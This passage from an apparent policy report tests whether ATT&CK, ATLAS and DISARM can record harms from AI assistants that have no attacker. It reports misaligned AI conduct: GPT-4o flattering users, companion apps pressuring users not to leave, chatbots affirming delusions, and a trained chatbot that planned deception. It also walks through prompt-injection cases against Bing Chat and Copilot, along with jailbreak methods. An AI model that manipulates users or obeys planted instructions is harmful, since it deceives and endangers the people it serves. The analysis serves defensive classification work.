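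ATT&CK has an entry for manipulating people, Social Engineering, which became a separate technique in v19. D3 Security describes it as covering manipulation that relies on trust, whether by email, by phone or through a help desk. To detect it, defenders look for a suspicious interaction followed by an unusual action that the user authorised, such as a password reset or a payment. A person who empties a savings account after a week of praise from a chatbot might leave a similar trace. But attackers use social engineering to gain something, usually access or money, and nobody in the GPT-4o case was after either.

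The other three test cases also fail:

- Training on simulated approval took place in a laboratory, so MITRE's evidence rule excludes it before anyone asks about an adversary.
- The delusional spirals happened to real people and left detailed logs, but they involved no intrusion, and the harm was to the users' minds and lives.
- The companion apps' farewells come closest, since they are repeatable methods with an apparent purpose, but nobody has established whose purpose it was, and no computer system suffered.

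### Who could be the adversary?

The obvious repair is to name somebody as the adversary, and there are three candidates.

If the attacker is the developer, the GPT-4o entry has to list OpenAI as a group, with flattery as its technique and, presumably, keeping people on ChatGPT as its goal. This assumes that OpenAI flattered users on purpose. The available evidence points to a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but ATT&CK has no field for carelessness. It would list OpenAI beside espionage groups as the source of a persistent threat. Defenders reading the entry would try to block the company, but OpenAI's own training staff most needed to act on the problem.

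Naming the model as the attacker assumes that it has goals and that its behaviour serves them. Some frameworks for controlling advanced AI do treat the model as a possible adversary. Of the four examples, the simulated training best supports this view, because the chatbot's hidden reasoning often included plans to deceive, but that is weak evidence of intent. There is no evidence that GPT-4o had a plan. Naming the model would also imply that restoring the earlier version had defeated an attacker, and it would leave out the people who chose the rewards and approved the release.

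Naming the user as the attacker is sometimes right, because people do attack chatbots. The participant in the delusional spirals who kept pasting in the ritual text seemed to be doing so. But an entry for that case would list the person who was harmed as the attacker and the product as the victim. It would also point to the usual response to attackers, banning the account.

Writing "unknown" would not let an analyst avoid this choice for the GPT-4o update, because its developer is known and there was no attack. ATT&CK accepts reports of attacks that nobody has traced to a named group, but these still involve an attacker. For example, v20 includes a campaign against Mexican government infrastructure, apparently the one in Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, where an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to carry out core parts of the intrusion.

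The farewell study is the hardest example because the developer may actually be the adversary. If a developer instructed a companion app to stop users from leaving, the developer had a purpose and the farewell messages served it effectively. An entry naming the developer as adversary would then be right about the intent, though it would still lack an intrusion and a damaged system. But De Freitas and colleagues think the behaviour could also be a side effect of fine-tuning, in which case the same entry would falsely accuse the developer. The cause may also differ between apps.

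In their guidance on ATT&CK, Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless a report states it or nothing else could explain what happened. They are writing about techniques, but the same caution should apply to motives. Since the cause of the farewells is unknown, a careful analyst would have to leave the tactic blank, but every technique in ATT&CK must have one.

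### Is the omission a defect?

Many security professionals would reply that ATT&CK is useful because it is narrow. MITRE (2026) describes the framework as a common language for threat-informed defence, which means planning defences around what attackers are known to do. A company's security team can search its logs for signs of password theft and block the method used. It can't do much about a chatbot supplier's reward signal. Adding flattery to the matrix would give the team another box to fill, and Strom and colleagues already warn against treating the matrix as a checklist. It would also weaken the evidence rule, because MITRE would have to judge product design as well as attack reports.

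MITRE has usually kept neighbouring subjects separate from ATT&CK. Strom and colleagues refer readers who want a full list of ways to attack software to two other MITRE catalogues, CAPEC for attack patterns and CWE for software weaknesses. They also mention a misinformation project that borrowed ATT&CK's method without becoming part of it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models did not fully capture the ways of attacking AI systems. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes work inspired by ATT&CK on insider threats and fraud. These projects go well beyond network intrusion, but the people they describe are still acting against somebody.

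This objection is mostly right. Security and product safety should keep separate catalogues, because a team that trains a model needs to know which reward or release decision produced the behaviour, which doesn't help someone trying to stop an intruder. A combined matrix would be less useful to both teams.

The omission becomes a problem when people use a list of attacks as a list of everything that can go wrong. A company could defend its chatbot against every relevant technique in ATT&CK, and the chatbot could still encourage delusions. OpenAI's launch tests left a similar gap by focusing on malicious users.

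Even when describing cyberattacks, ATT&CK can miss what matters most about them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It recorded 13,873 observations of what the account holders did and matched every one to a category in v18. But v18 had no entry for the way the most dangerous attackers combined these actions, which was to let an AI agent run the stages of an attack and decide on its own what to do next.

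Their clearest example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the group's ATT&CK profile looked fairly ordinary. The group still received the maximum risk score of 100 because it had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the operation by itself. ATT&CK had an entry for each action, but the danger came from the sequence of actions, as it can in a delusional spiral.

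This gap doesn't show that ATT&CK should cover harm without an attacker, because GTG-1002 was an attacker and MITRE can add entries for what it did. Anthropic is discussing such changes with MITRE, and v20 has since added techniques focused on AI or enabled by it, so the gap may already be smaller.

The scoring method that Guru and colleagues used is more relevant to the missing adversary. Security teams traditionally estimate risk by multiplication:

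risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

The attacker's intent counts towards the threat, so the threat can be zero if nobody means any harm. Multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact then gives zero, however bad the result. To keep such cases in view, Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead, allowing up to 35 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 30 for impact. They imagine a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. With invented figures of 0, 30 and 20, this case scores 0 by multiplication and 50 by addition. The added score reflects how much attention the case deserves, but no longer predicts whether an attack would succeed.

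The method still rates the people who use a model, not the company that trained it, so it wouldn't work for GPT-4o as it stands. But analysts can use it to record a dangerous event without first deciding that somebody intended it. The farewell messages need the same treatment. Analysts could record them in a product-safety catalogue now, leave the cause open, and add intent later if a developer's instruction to keep users from leaving came to light.

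## ATLAS: attacks on AI systems and the harms that follow

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026) applies the method of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. Unlike ATT&CK, it has entries for harm to people, including one called User Harm, so an analyst can classify more of a flattering chatbot's record with it.

### What ATLAS adds to ATT&CK

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, such as Reconnaissance, Persistence and Impact, and link to the originals. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means getting access to the model, which can be as simple as using a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging means preparing the attack, for example by training a copy of the model to practise on.

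MITRE also publishes case studies, each written as a chain of steps. A step names the technique and the tactic it served. In a case from 2023, Kai Greshake of Saarland University showed how an attacker could turn Microsoft's Bing Chat against its users:

1. Resource Development: the attacker builds a website that contains instructions for the chatbot.
2. Defense Evasion: the attacker sets the instructions in font size 0, so that human visitors don't notice them.
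3. Execution: a user chats with Bing while the site is open. Bing Chat reads the page and follows the instructions, which is known as prompt injection.
4. Initial Access: the chatbot starts talking like a pirate, coaxes the user into giving their name and encourages them to click a link that passes it on.
5. Impact: the attacker can use the information for identity theft or fraud. The technique listed for this step is User Harm.

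In the fourth step, a chatbot in a product that Microsoft offered in good faith manipulates a person. ATLAS can describe this because somebody planted the instructions.

In ATLAS, as in ATT&CK, the tactic depends on the attacker's purpose. Fooling a model counts as Initial Access in a case study where fraudsters used faked videos to get into a Shanghai tax system, and as Defense Evasion in another where researchers got malware past a Kaspersky detector.

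Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE added in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" means a red team or similar exercise has shown it working on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. With these labels, ATLAS can include techniques shown only in research, whereas ATT&CK's evidence rule excludes laboratory demonstrations. The labels can lag behind events, though. The July release labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as only Feasible, although the entry cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

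The catalogue grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 68 in July 2026, and Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates it every month.

### The wording of External Harms

ATLAS classifies damage outside the attacked system under the technique External Harms (AML.T0048), which has five sub-techniques: Financial Harm, Reputational Harm, Societal Harm, User Harm and AI Intellectual Property Theft. These cover harm to the organisation that runs the system, its users and the general public, so they include the victims in the four test cases.

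MITRE's definition of External Harms does not fit the harms from GPT-4o because it requires adversaries who abuse their access to a victim system and cause harm "to further their goals". No one abused access to GPT-4o, and the people who released it had no known wish to hurt its users.

The definition of User Harm is looser. It covers many types of harm "directed at or felt by individual victims of the attack". Because the harm need only be "felt by" a victim, the attacker need not have meant to hurt the user. A delusion or the loss of someone's savings could qualify, but only if there was an attack.

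Societal Harm comes closest to covering the test cases, because its definition mentions neither an adversary nor an attack. It covers harmful outcomes for the public or for vulnerable groups, and its example is children seeing vulgar content. People prone to delusions could be such a group, and so could the susceptible minority in Williams and colleagues' simulation. But Societal Harm is listed under External Harms, which requires an adversary. An analyst could therefore cite the wording of Societal Harm to file the GPT-4o update there, but doing so would conflict with the wording of External Harms.

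These entries are also odd as techniques, because a technique is supposed to be a means and "User Harm" names a result. This doesn't matter much in the Bing Chat case, since the fourth step explains how the chatbot influenced the user. But when no earlier step fits, User Harm records only that someone suffered and omits the process harm. It also fits poorly under the Impact tactic, which MITRE defines as an attempt to disrupt or destroy "your AI systems and data", which don't include users.

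The entries' names are broader than their definitions, which could mislead people. A company that searches ATLAS for harm to users will find an entry and may conclude that ATLAS covers the ways its chatbot could hurt users.

### Faults that appear only when someone exploits them

A language model can hallucinate, or make something up, without an attacker. For example, it may recommend a software package that doesn't exist. ATLAS has two techniques that involve hallucinations, and both begin with an adversary. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062), the adversary questions a model to find out which names it invents. In Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060), the adversary registers one of those names and waits for victims to follow the model's advice.

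The case study comes from the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security. Researchers asked ChatGPT how to upload a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. ChatGPT told them to install a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist in the public registry. The researchers uploaded an empty package under that name and tracked more than 30,000 downloads. An attacker could have uploaded malware under the same name.

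MITRE's focus on the attacker is reasonable here. Until someone registers the invented name, a developer who tries to install the package gets an error message and loses a few minutes. But neither entry covers harm from an invented drug dose, which can hurt the first person who believes it.

LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) has the same gap. It describes an adversary who prompts a model to make its answers look more reliable than they are. The model might adapt its language to seem trustworthy, push the user towards certain actions, or alter the links and suggested next steps. A sub-technique covers citations, including made-up ones. In a 2024 exercise, the security company Zenity emailed false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, along with hidden instructions that made Copilot cite the email as its source. The citation would have given a user about to make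 a payment a reason to trust the wrong account number.

Assistants can do most of this without an attacker's prompting. They invent citations. The companion apps told users there was one more thing to hear before they left, which is a kind of suggested next step. In the delusional spirals, chatbots claimed to be sentient, which presumably made their declarations of love more believable. AML.T0067 describes all of these outputs quite well, but not their cause.

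One ATLAS entry, Deploy AI Agent, covers the possibility that a model may take actions nobody told it to take. It describes attackers who launch an agent on a victim's system and let it decide how to pursue their goals. MITRE notes that this involves a loss of control for the adversary.

The mitigations are less tied to attackers than the techniques are. There are 37, and three of them would make sense if nobody had ever attacked a chatbot:

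- Generative AI Guardrails check a model's output before the user sees it, for instance for unsupported claims.
- Generative AI Guidelines are standing instructions that steer the model away from false information and unsafe advice. OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o problem, a new system prompt, is an example.
- Generative AI Model Alignment means training a model towards human values, with aims that include removing hallucinations and avoiding bad effects on society.

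According to the alignment entry, fine-tuning can undo what a model learned earlier, and developers need a thorough plan for testing the updated model. That is close to what went wrong in April 2025. But the entry also lists reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a common way to align a model, and a version of that method probably caused the flattery. Because ATLAS pairs attacks with defences, it has no obvious place for a harm caused by a defence.

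### Does any case study lack an adversary?

MITRE fills in the "actor" field for all 68 ATLAS cases, so on paper each one has an attacker. Fifty of the cases are exercises, in which the actor is usually a security company or a group of academics. The other 18 are incidents, and nine of those have an unknown actor, which still counts as an attacker, as it does in ATT&CK.

The closest case to an exception is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. In 2020 it had misconfigured its private code repository, so anyone could register an account. MITRE classes this as an incident and lists the actor as researchers at the security firm spiderSilk, who found the flaw. Some of the later steps in the entry are things that adversaries "could have" done. The fault was the company's own, as it was with GPT-4o, but the case qualified for ATLAS because an outsider could gain access. If the GPT-4o case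 were recorded the same way, the actor would be the first user to notice the flattery.

The Tay case is closer to the harms this report considers. Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and let it learn from its conversations. Users of the forum 4chan coordinated to feed it racist and abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and Tay began to direct similar language at others. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. ATLAS records the main step of the attack as Training Data Poisoning.

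Like Tay, GPT-4o learned from its users' reactions and picked up behavior its makers didn't want, but the people who clicked thumbs-up were only saying they liked an answer. ATLAS can therefore record a bad feedback loop if users meant to corrupt the model, but not if they were using it as intended. Even in Tay's case, ATLAS lists Microsoft's decision to let strangers train the bot only as the weakness the attackers exploited, though a product team would probably want that decision at the top of the record.

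ATLAS draws some of its evidence from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Four case studies cite it: Tay, the hallucinated packages, a scheme that used stolen credentials to run other people's cloud models, and a deepfake tool for opening fraudulent accounts. The entry on Deepfake-Assisted Phishing cites ten more reports, all about impersonation or attempted fraud. Of these fourteen, only Tay and the hallucinated packages involve a model misbehaving towards ordinary users, and ATLAS includes both because of what an attacker did or could do with the behaviour.

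### Entering the delusional spirals

The table treats the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed as a single ATLAS case study.

| Part of the case study | What ATLAS cases put there | The delusional spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Incident or exercise | Incident, since real people came to harm |
| Actor | An attacker, a research team or "unknown" | Nobody |
| Target | A system, a company or a group of users | The 19 participants |
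| Reporter | Whoever reported the incident | Moore and colleagues |
| Date | One date, to the day, month or year | Many conversations, each with its own dates |
| First steps | How the attacker prepared and reached the model | The participants opened a chatbot and typed |
| Middle steps | What the attacker did to or through the model | Affirmation, declarations of love and claims of sentience, which nobody had planted |
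| Last step | Often a form of External Harms | User Harm, if there had been an attack |
| Mitigations | Measures against the techniques used | Guardrails, guidelines and alignment |

ATLAS fits better than ATT&CK. Its target can be a group of people, such as "ChatGPT users" in the hallucination case. It also has a suitable name for the last step, and some of its mitigations are relevant. But it has nothing for the middle steps, where the chatbot contributed to the harm.

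An analyst trying to fill the middle would find that ATLAS describes the participants' behaviour better than the chatbot's. LLM Jailbreak covers ways of getting a model to drop its safeguards, such as giving it a new persona, or building trust with harmless messages and then gradually introducing prohibited requests. The participant who kept pasting in the ritual text fits this entry well, so the best-matching technique would again cast the person who was harmed as the attacker.

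The gradual escalation in ATLAS also describes a spiral fairly well, except that in ATLAS the human steers the model, whereas in the logs each influenced the other.

The other three cases fare as follows:

- **The GPT-4o update:** User Harm names the right victims, but the steps before it would be a training run and a product release, and neither is an attacker's technique.
- **Training on simulated approval:** ATLAS accepts laboratory evidence and lists researchers as actors, but Williams and colleagues were imitating ordinary users. Filing their work as Training Data Poisoning would send defenders looking for tampered ratings.
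- **The companion apps' farewells:** these match the part of AML.T0067 about pushing users towards certain actions. Even if a developer did order them, the entry would be a strange fit, because developers don't need to attack their own app.

### The smallest rewording

Two edits would be enough for ATLAS to cover the spirals. The first would change "victims of the attack" to "people" in User Harm. The second would change the opening of its parent entry, External Harms, which would otherwise still require an adversary. The new opening could read: "An AI system may cause harms external to that system, whether an adversary abuses it or people use it normally."

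The delusional spirals and the GPT-4o update now count as User Harm. The farewells might also count, depending on whether a small amount of unwanted conversation is a harm. The simulation had no real users who could be harmed, but it could support the entry as research evidence.

The first problem is that each step in a case study needs a tactic, and all 16 tactic definitions open with "The adversary is". Recording a spiral under Impact would imply that somebody was trying to damage an AI system. MITRE could leave the tactic blank, but the matrix is arranged by tactic, so the entry would have no column. MITRE could instead redefine Impact as a set of results rather than an aim, but Impact would then differ in meaning from the ATT&CK tactic it links to, and a security team that uses both catalogues would have to keep track of two meanings.

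An ATLAS case study of the spirals would have only one step, User Harm, instead of a chain. To describe what led to the harm, ATLAS would need new techniques such as "affirming a delusion" or "rewarding flattery in training". Each technique would need a tactic, so the small edit would soon require larger changes to the framework.

The maturity label would also need a new meaning. User Harm is already labelled Realized, a label for techniques that attackers have used. The harm in the spirals was real, but nobody used it as a technique.

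Most of ATLAS's 37 mitigations stop or slow an attacker, for example by encrypting the model, checking users' identities or verifying that no one has altered a file. These measures don't help a user whose chatbot agrees with everything. Suppose a thief steals one company's customer chat histories, and another company's assistant encourages delusions. Both companies would look up the User Harm entry and find the same list of measures, although the first needs to close a leak and the second needs to change its assistant's training.

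Some measures might help the second company by accident. MITRE recommends limiting how many requests a user can make, mainly to hinder people trying to copy or probe a model. Such a limit would also interrupt a conversation that had been going on all night. But none of the 37 mitigations involves withdrawing a bad release, as OpenAI did with the April update.

The rewording would also make ATLAS harder to use for testing. In July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation that tells AI red teams to choose adversary behaviours from ATLAS, define the adversary's objectives and act them out. A red team can do this for prompt injection but not for the reworded User Harm, because the new cases have no adversary. A tester would instead have to play the user, say someone lonely who has come to believe they made a great discovery, and watch what the chatbot does. This is a good test, and De Freitas and colleagues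 did something similar in their audit of companion apps.

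## DISARM: a catalogue of influence operations

DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) describes attempts to change what people believe and do, such as a government's use of fake news sites before a foreign election. The people who run these campaigns, called operators, target human minds, so DISARM is closer to the harms from chatbots than ATT&CK and ATLAS, which describe attacks on computer systems.

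### Origin and structure

DISARM began as AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques), launched in 2019 by a working group of the Credibility Coalition, a network concerned with the reliability of online information. CogSecCollab, a non-profit that grew out of the group, explains in *About the DISARM frameworks* that the founders followed the style of ATT&CK so that DISARM would fit existing security tools. MITRE and Florida International University later built an extended version called SP!CE. According to *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025), AMITT and SP!CE merged into DISARM in 2022. A British organisation, the DISARM Foundation, now maintains it.

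The current version in the Foundation's GitHub repository is 1.6.1. According to Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide by a group that investigates disinformation, this version has 16 tactics and 391 techniques, 288 of them sub-techniques. The tactics fall into four phases:

- **Plan** (three tactics): the operator chooses a goal and studies the audience.
- **Prepare** (six): the operator develops a story, writes the content, sets up accounts, makes them look legitimate, tailors the message and picks channels.
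- **Execute** (six): the operator tests the message, delivers it, spreads it, attacks opponents, gets people to act offline and keeps the campaign alive.
- **Assess** (one): the operator measures how well it worked.

All of this belongs to the Red framework, which covers what manipulators do. The Blue framework lists 140 ways defenders can respond. Volunteers drew up the Blue list at a workshop in 2019 and included measures they had seen authoritarian governments use, such as censorship. The DISARM Foundation, in *DISARM Framework*, advises caution with the Blue list and is working on an alternative based on democratic values.

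Debunk.org used the codes when it investigated a group of pro-Kremlin accounts on X that seemed to have been suspended but had changed their names and carried on. It coded the name changes as Change Names of Information Assets (T0128.005) and the group's AI-written posts as Develop AI-Generated Text (T0085.001). In another case, a fake journalist lured candidates in Lithuania's 2024 presidential election into interviews, which a Belarusian channel then dubbed and posted on YouTube. The cases look very different, but both include Distort Facts (T0023) and Geographic Segmentation (T0072.001). With enough coded cases, an analyst can count how often each technique recurs without reading every report.

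The codes also reduce the need for translation, which helped the World Health Organization when it used DISARM to counter anti-vaccination campaigns across Europe. Other users include NATO, the United Nations and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. In 2023 the EU and the United States made DISARM part of a common standard for sharing cases of foreign manipulation.

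The DISARM Foundation accepts both hypothetical and observed behaviour, so DISARM has no equivalent of ATT&CK's evidence rule. A laboratory result such as the training on simulated approval could therefore qualify for inclusion.

### Techniques that resemble an assistant's behaviour

DISARM has no technique called "emotional appeal". The nearest entries in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques* describe using emotions people already have. Integrate Target Audience Vulnerabilities into Narrative (T0083) means building a campaign around an audience's weaknesses, fears and enemies. Provoke (T0138.002) means arousing people to act, for instance by using moral outrage to get them to protest or commit violence. The April version of GPT-4o did something similar to individual users when it fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

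Several techniques involve tailoring messages to an audience. In Psychographic Segmentation (T0072.004), an operator divides the audience by their values and how they make decisions, using surveys or data bought from social media companies. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to do a version of this from the conversation alone. In Create Localised Content (T0101), an operator writes in a community's own language and dialect to blend in. Good assistants also adapt their language to the user, and people don't object, so tailoring alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

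The Foundation also describes echo chambers, where people interact only with others who already agree with them. Create Echo Chambers/Filter Bubbles (T0102.002) covers operators who set them up. A delusional spiral is rather like an echo chamber, but it involves only one person.

DISARM has two techniques for describing false legitimacy. Analysts use Present Persona (T0097) to record who an account appears to be, such as a journalist, an expert or a romantic suitor. They use Persona Legitimacy (T0143) to record whether that persona is authentic, fabricated, an impersonation or a parody. They can therefore note that an account presents itself as a journalist before they know whether it belongs to one. In the entry for experts, the Foundation acknowledges that real experts can make mistakes.

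An analyst could code a chatbot that claims to be sentient and in love as both a romantic suitor and a fabricated persona. Companion apps are harder to code because they sell an openly artificial partner. If the romance is acknowledged role-play, none of DISARM's four kinds of persona legitimacy fits.

DISARM includes AI systems as equipment for influence operations. AI LLM Platform (T0154.001) includes ChatGPT, which operators use to write text, sometimes by bypassing its safeguards. Content Recommendation Algorithm (T0153.006) covers software that selects which posts people see, usually by predicting what they will engage with. Such software influences people in pursuit of a company's own metrics, much like an assistant trained on ratings, but DISARM lists it as a channel through which operators reach an audience.

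The tactic Drive Online Harms sounds like the obvious place for harm from an assistant, but its five main techniques are mostly ways to silence people:

- using state power to get critical posts removed
- harassing people who hold opposing views
- deleting or blocking opposing content through cyber operations
- getting opponents' posts or accounts taken down by abusing a platform's rules
- stripping claims of their context as they move between platforms

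The typical victim in DISARM is a critic of the campaign. When a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, the user isn't an opponent and the chatbot isn't meant to silence them.

Emotional distress appears under another tactic, Plan Objectives, in the technique Cause Harm (T0140). The technique covers distress that a campaign aims to inflict, either for its own sake or to coerce someone, so an analyst can't use it for distress that nobody intended.

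DISARM codes also don't show how many people saw a message or whether it changed their beliefs, as Debunk.org points out. Its analysts record those facts with a separate scheme called ABCDE, which covers the actor, behaviour, content, degree of spread and effect. A researcher who wanted to record the outcome harm of a delusional spiral would need a similar scheme.

### Where intent comes in

Some techniques differ only in motive. DISARM codes ruining an opponent's reputation as Smear (T0135.001) if the operator does it to gain an advantage, and as Defame (T0140.001) if the sole aim is to hurt the person.

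DISARM also gives different codes to flooding a hashtag to promote a message and flooding it to make the hashtag useless. The Foundation tells analysts to infer the motive and, if they can't, to use the general code, Flood Information Space (T0049). This lets analysts record what happened without specifying the motive, but even the general code assumes a threat actor who has one.

The fourth EEAS report on foreign information manipulation and interference (EEAS, 2026) defines an incident as an action by one or more threat actors who pursue specific objectives with "the intent to deceive". The wider activity that the EEAS tracks is mostly legal. It must have the potential to damage values or political processes, though actual damage is not required. A flattering chatbot might meet those conditions, but the activity must also be intentional and coordinated.

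The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 35% of them to Russia or China. Under its definitions, an incident can count even if the threat actor is unknown, but someone must have intended to deceive.

The older distinction between disinformation and misinformation also depends on intent. Both are false, but people spread disinformation to deceive and misinformation without malice. The same text can be both. Under Plagiarise Content (T0084.002), the Foundation describes operators who take misinformation that others shared innocently and use it as disinformation.

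Misinformation needs no attacker, so the category can include some chatbot harms. It covers an assistant that gives the wrong tax deadline, and perhaps one that calls a bad business plan brilliant. But it excludes manipulation that uses no false information, as manipulation often doesn't. For example, a companion chatbot might say it has one more thing to tell a user to keep them talking, and that may well be true.

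The EEAS definition requires intent but not falsehood. A network of fake accounts that spreads an accurate story can still count, because the accounts mislead people about who is speaking. The term "misinformation" covers falsehoods spread without intent, but the companion's hook may involve neither falsehood nor intent, so it may not fit either category.

The EEAS's own report describes operators who flood the internet with false information so that language models will repeat it. A user who gets one of those false answers has been the target of foreign manipulation, but a user who gets the same answer because the model learned it from a careless blog has not, though the effect on the user may be identical. This distinction by source is sensible for a diplomatic service, which can sanction an operator but can't do much about a careless blogger.

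### Entering the farewells

The companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye are a good test of DISARM because they are short messages meant to change what the user does. The table gives the nearest DISARM technique for each kind of reply.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Nearest technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The user is leaving too soon | Discourage (T0139.001) | Plan Objectives |
| The companion will suffer | Integrate Target Audience Vulnerabilities into Narrative (T0083) | Develop Narratives |
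| The user must answer first | Motivate to Act (T0138) | Plan Objectives |
| There is something more to hear | Create Clickbait (T0016) | Microtarget |
| A character grabs the user's arm | Intimidate (T0140.002) | Plan Objectives |
| The companion ignores the goodbye | None | None |

The remaining parts of the record fit DISARM to varying degrees. The companion's character goes under Present Persona. Comment or Reply on Content (T0116) covers replies sent through something the operator controls, which describes a company's own app quite well. In the Assess phase, Behaviour Changes (T0133.001) covers measuring what the audience did afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues measured this in their experiments, but it is unknown whether the companies do.

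This entry is much fuller than ATT&CK or ATLAS allows. An analyst could search for other cases with the same codes and find scams and propaganda that work on people in similar ways.

However, three of the five techniques in the table are objectives, which the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* defines as goals that the threat actor wishes to achieve. Discourage is a form of Dissuade from Acting (T0139), which means keeping the target from doing something "unfavourable to the attacker". That wording fits the farewells only if a company ordered them, and it is not known whether one did.

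Without the objectives, the entry would show a persona that used clickbait and played on people's vulnerabilities in its replies, but it would omit the main reason to record the case, which is that the messages pressured people to stay.

The other test cases get partial matches:

- **The GPT-4o update:** Trial Content (T0020) covers testing messages to see which get the most engagement, which resembles OpenAI's trial with real users, but the code would present a product test as part of a propaganda campaign.
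- **Training on simulated approval:** Psychographic Segmentation describes how the chatbot treated susceptible users, although no one had told it to look for them.
- **The delusional spirals:** Create Echo Chambers/Filter Bubbles describes the constant agreement, but the user and the chatbot built the echo chamber together.

### Countermeasures with no operator to disrupt

An influence operation on social media involves an operator, a platform and an audience. Defenders can disrupt the operator, ask the platform to act or help the audience resist. An AI assistant has no such operator, and the company that runs the platform also made the system that writes the messages. The measures in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Blue framework* that target operators should therefore be useless, while those aimed at the platform or the audience might still work.

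Several of DISARM's countermeasures don't apply to a benign AI product because they assume a hostile operator. There are no botnet servers to seize, no troll farm employees to offer other jobs, and no operator whose banking could be cut off. There is also nobody to target with Expose Actor and Intentions (C00115). Poison the Monitoring & Evaluation Data (C00149), which spoils the figures an operator uses to tell whether a campaign is working, could do harm. Against a company that trains its assistant on user ratings, it would mean giving false ratings, which could make the assistant behave badly in new ways.

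Among DISARM's countermeasures, those that help the audience are the most applicable to benign AI products. Dampen Emotional Reaction (C00109) means calming people down after they have seen misinformation, for example with reassuring messages, and it applies whether or not anyone meant to upset them. Encourage In-Person Communication (C00021) and Repair Broken Social Connections (C00017) were meant for divided societies, but they would also suit someone who spends every evening with a companion app.

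Some of the measures for platforms also apply to AI products. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Metatechniques* sorts countermeasures into kinds, including friction, removal and daylight. Friction means slowing the spread or uptake of a message. A limit on engagement would work much like the request limits in ATLAS. Removal normally means taking down posts or accounts, but OpenAI did much the same to a whole model when it withdrew the April update. Daylight means making the manipulation visible, which works if it shows people the tactic but not if it has to name a culprit. The live warnings that Smith and colleagues tested are an encouraging example, although their chatbot had a planted objective.

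A few measures could do harm. For example, Distract from Noise with Addictive Content (C00086) could worsen compulsive use among people who already struggle to stop using a chatbot.

The Blue list has little that the people who train the assistant could use. The closest entry is C00120, an open dialogue about designing platforms to produce different outcomes. A training team would need something more specific, such as giving less weight to user ratings or delaying a launch when testers have doubts. This gap is understandable, because defenders normally have no say over how an operator trains its staff or software.

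### Labelling by machine

Coding cases by hand is slow and requires expertise. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model looked for patterns across a whole dataset, rather than labelling posts one at a time, and matched each pattern to a DISARM technique.

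The researchers used two datasets in which other people had already identified the manipulators:

- **X:** 40,863 Chinese-language posts about Guo Wengui, a businessman and critic of the Chinese government. They came from 617 accounts in a Chinese state-backed campaign and 157 ordinary accounts.
- **Telegram:** 595,814 comments on Moldovan channels before the 2025 election. They came from 30,297 accounts, of which investigators had verified 584 as bots.

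The model first explored each dataset without looking for anything suspicious. In each of the next 14 rounds, it chose a DISARM technique, predicted what traces the technique would leave, wrote database queries to look for them and scored the result. It then broke its findings into at most three specific claims per round, each of which became a rule for picking out accounts.

To check a rule, the researchers compared the accounts it picked out with the known manipulators. They used the odds ratio, which can be written as:

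odds ratio = (manipulators caught ÷ manipulators missed) ÷ (ordinary accounts caught ÷ ordinary accounts left alone)

A claim passed if it stated a clear threshold, its odds ratio was at least 3 and the result was unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if a rule flags 60 of 100 bots and 20 of 100 ordinary accounts (invented figures), its odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or 6.

| Dataset | Claims that passed | Techniques with at least one passing claim |
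|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 16 of 42 (38.1%) | 9 of 14 (64.3%) |
| X | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| Both | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 14 of 28 (50.0%) |

These figures show how often a pattern separates manipulators from ordinary accounts, not whether the model chose the right technique for it. The best finding on X was a burst of accounts created in August 2018, 97% of which belonged to the campaign. That is a strong signal, but weaker than it sounds, because about 80% of all the accounts in the dataset belonged to the campaign.

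The system looks like good value as a research aid. It took about 35 minutes of computing, cost $11.40 and found more than 30 Telegram bots that the human investigators had missed. But it missed some things the investigators had found, such as accounts that stayed active for many days in a row. Tseng and colleagues conclude that people are still needed to assess intent.

A language model could easily assign DISARM's clickbait code to an AI companion's farewell. The code might describe the wording fairly, but anyone who knows DISARM would take it to mean that the message was part of an operation, run by someone who wanted something from the audience.

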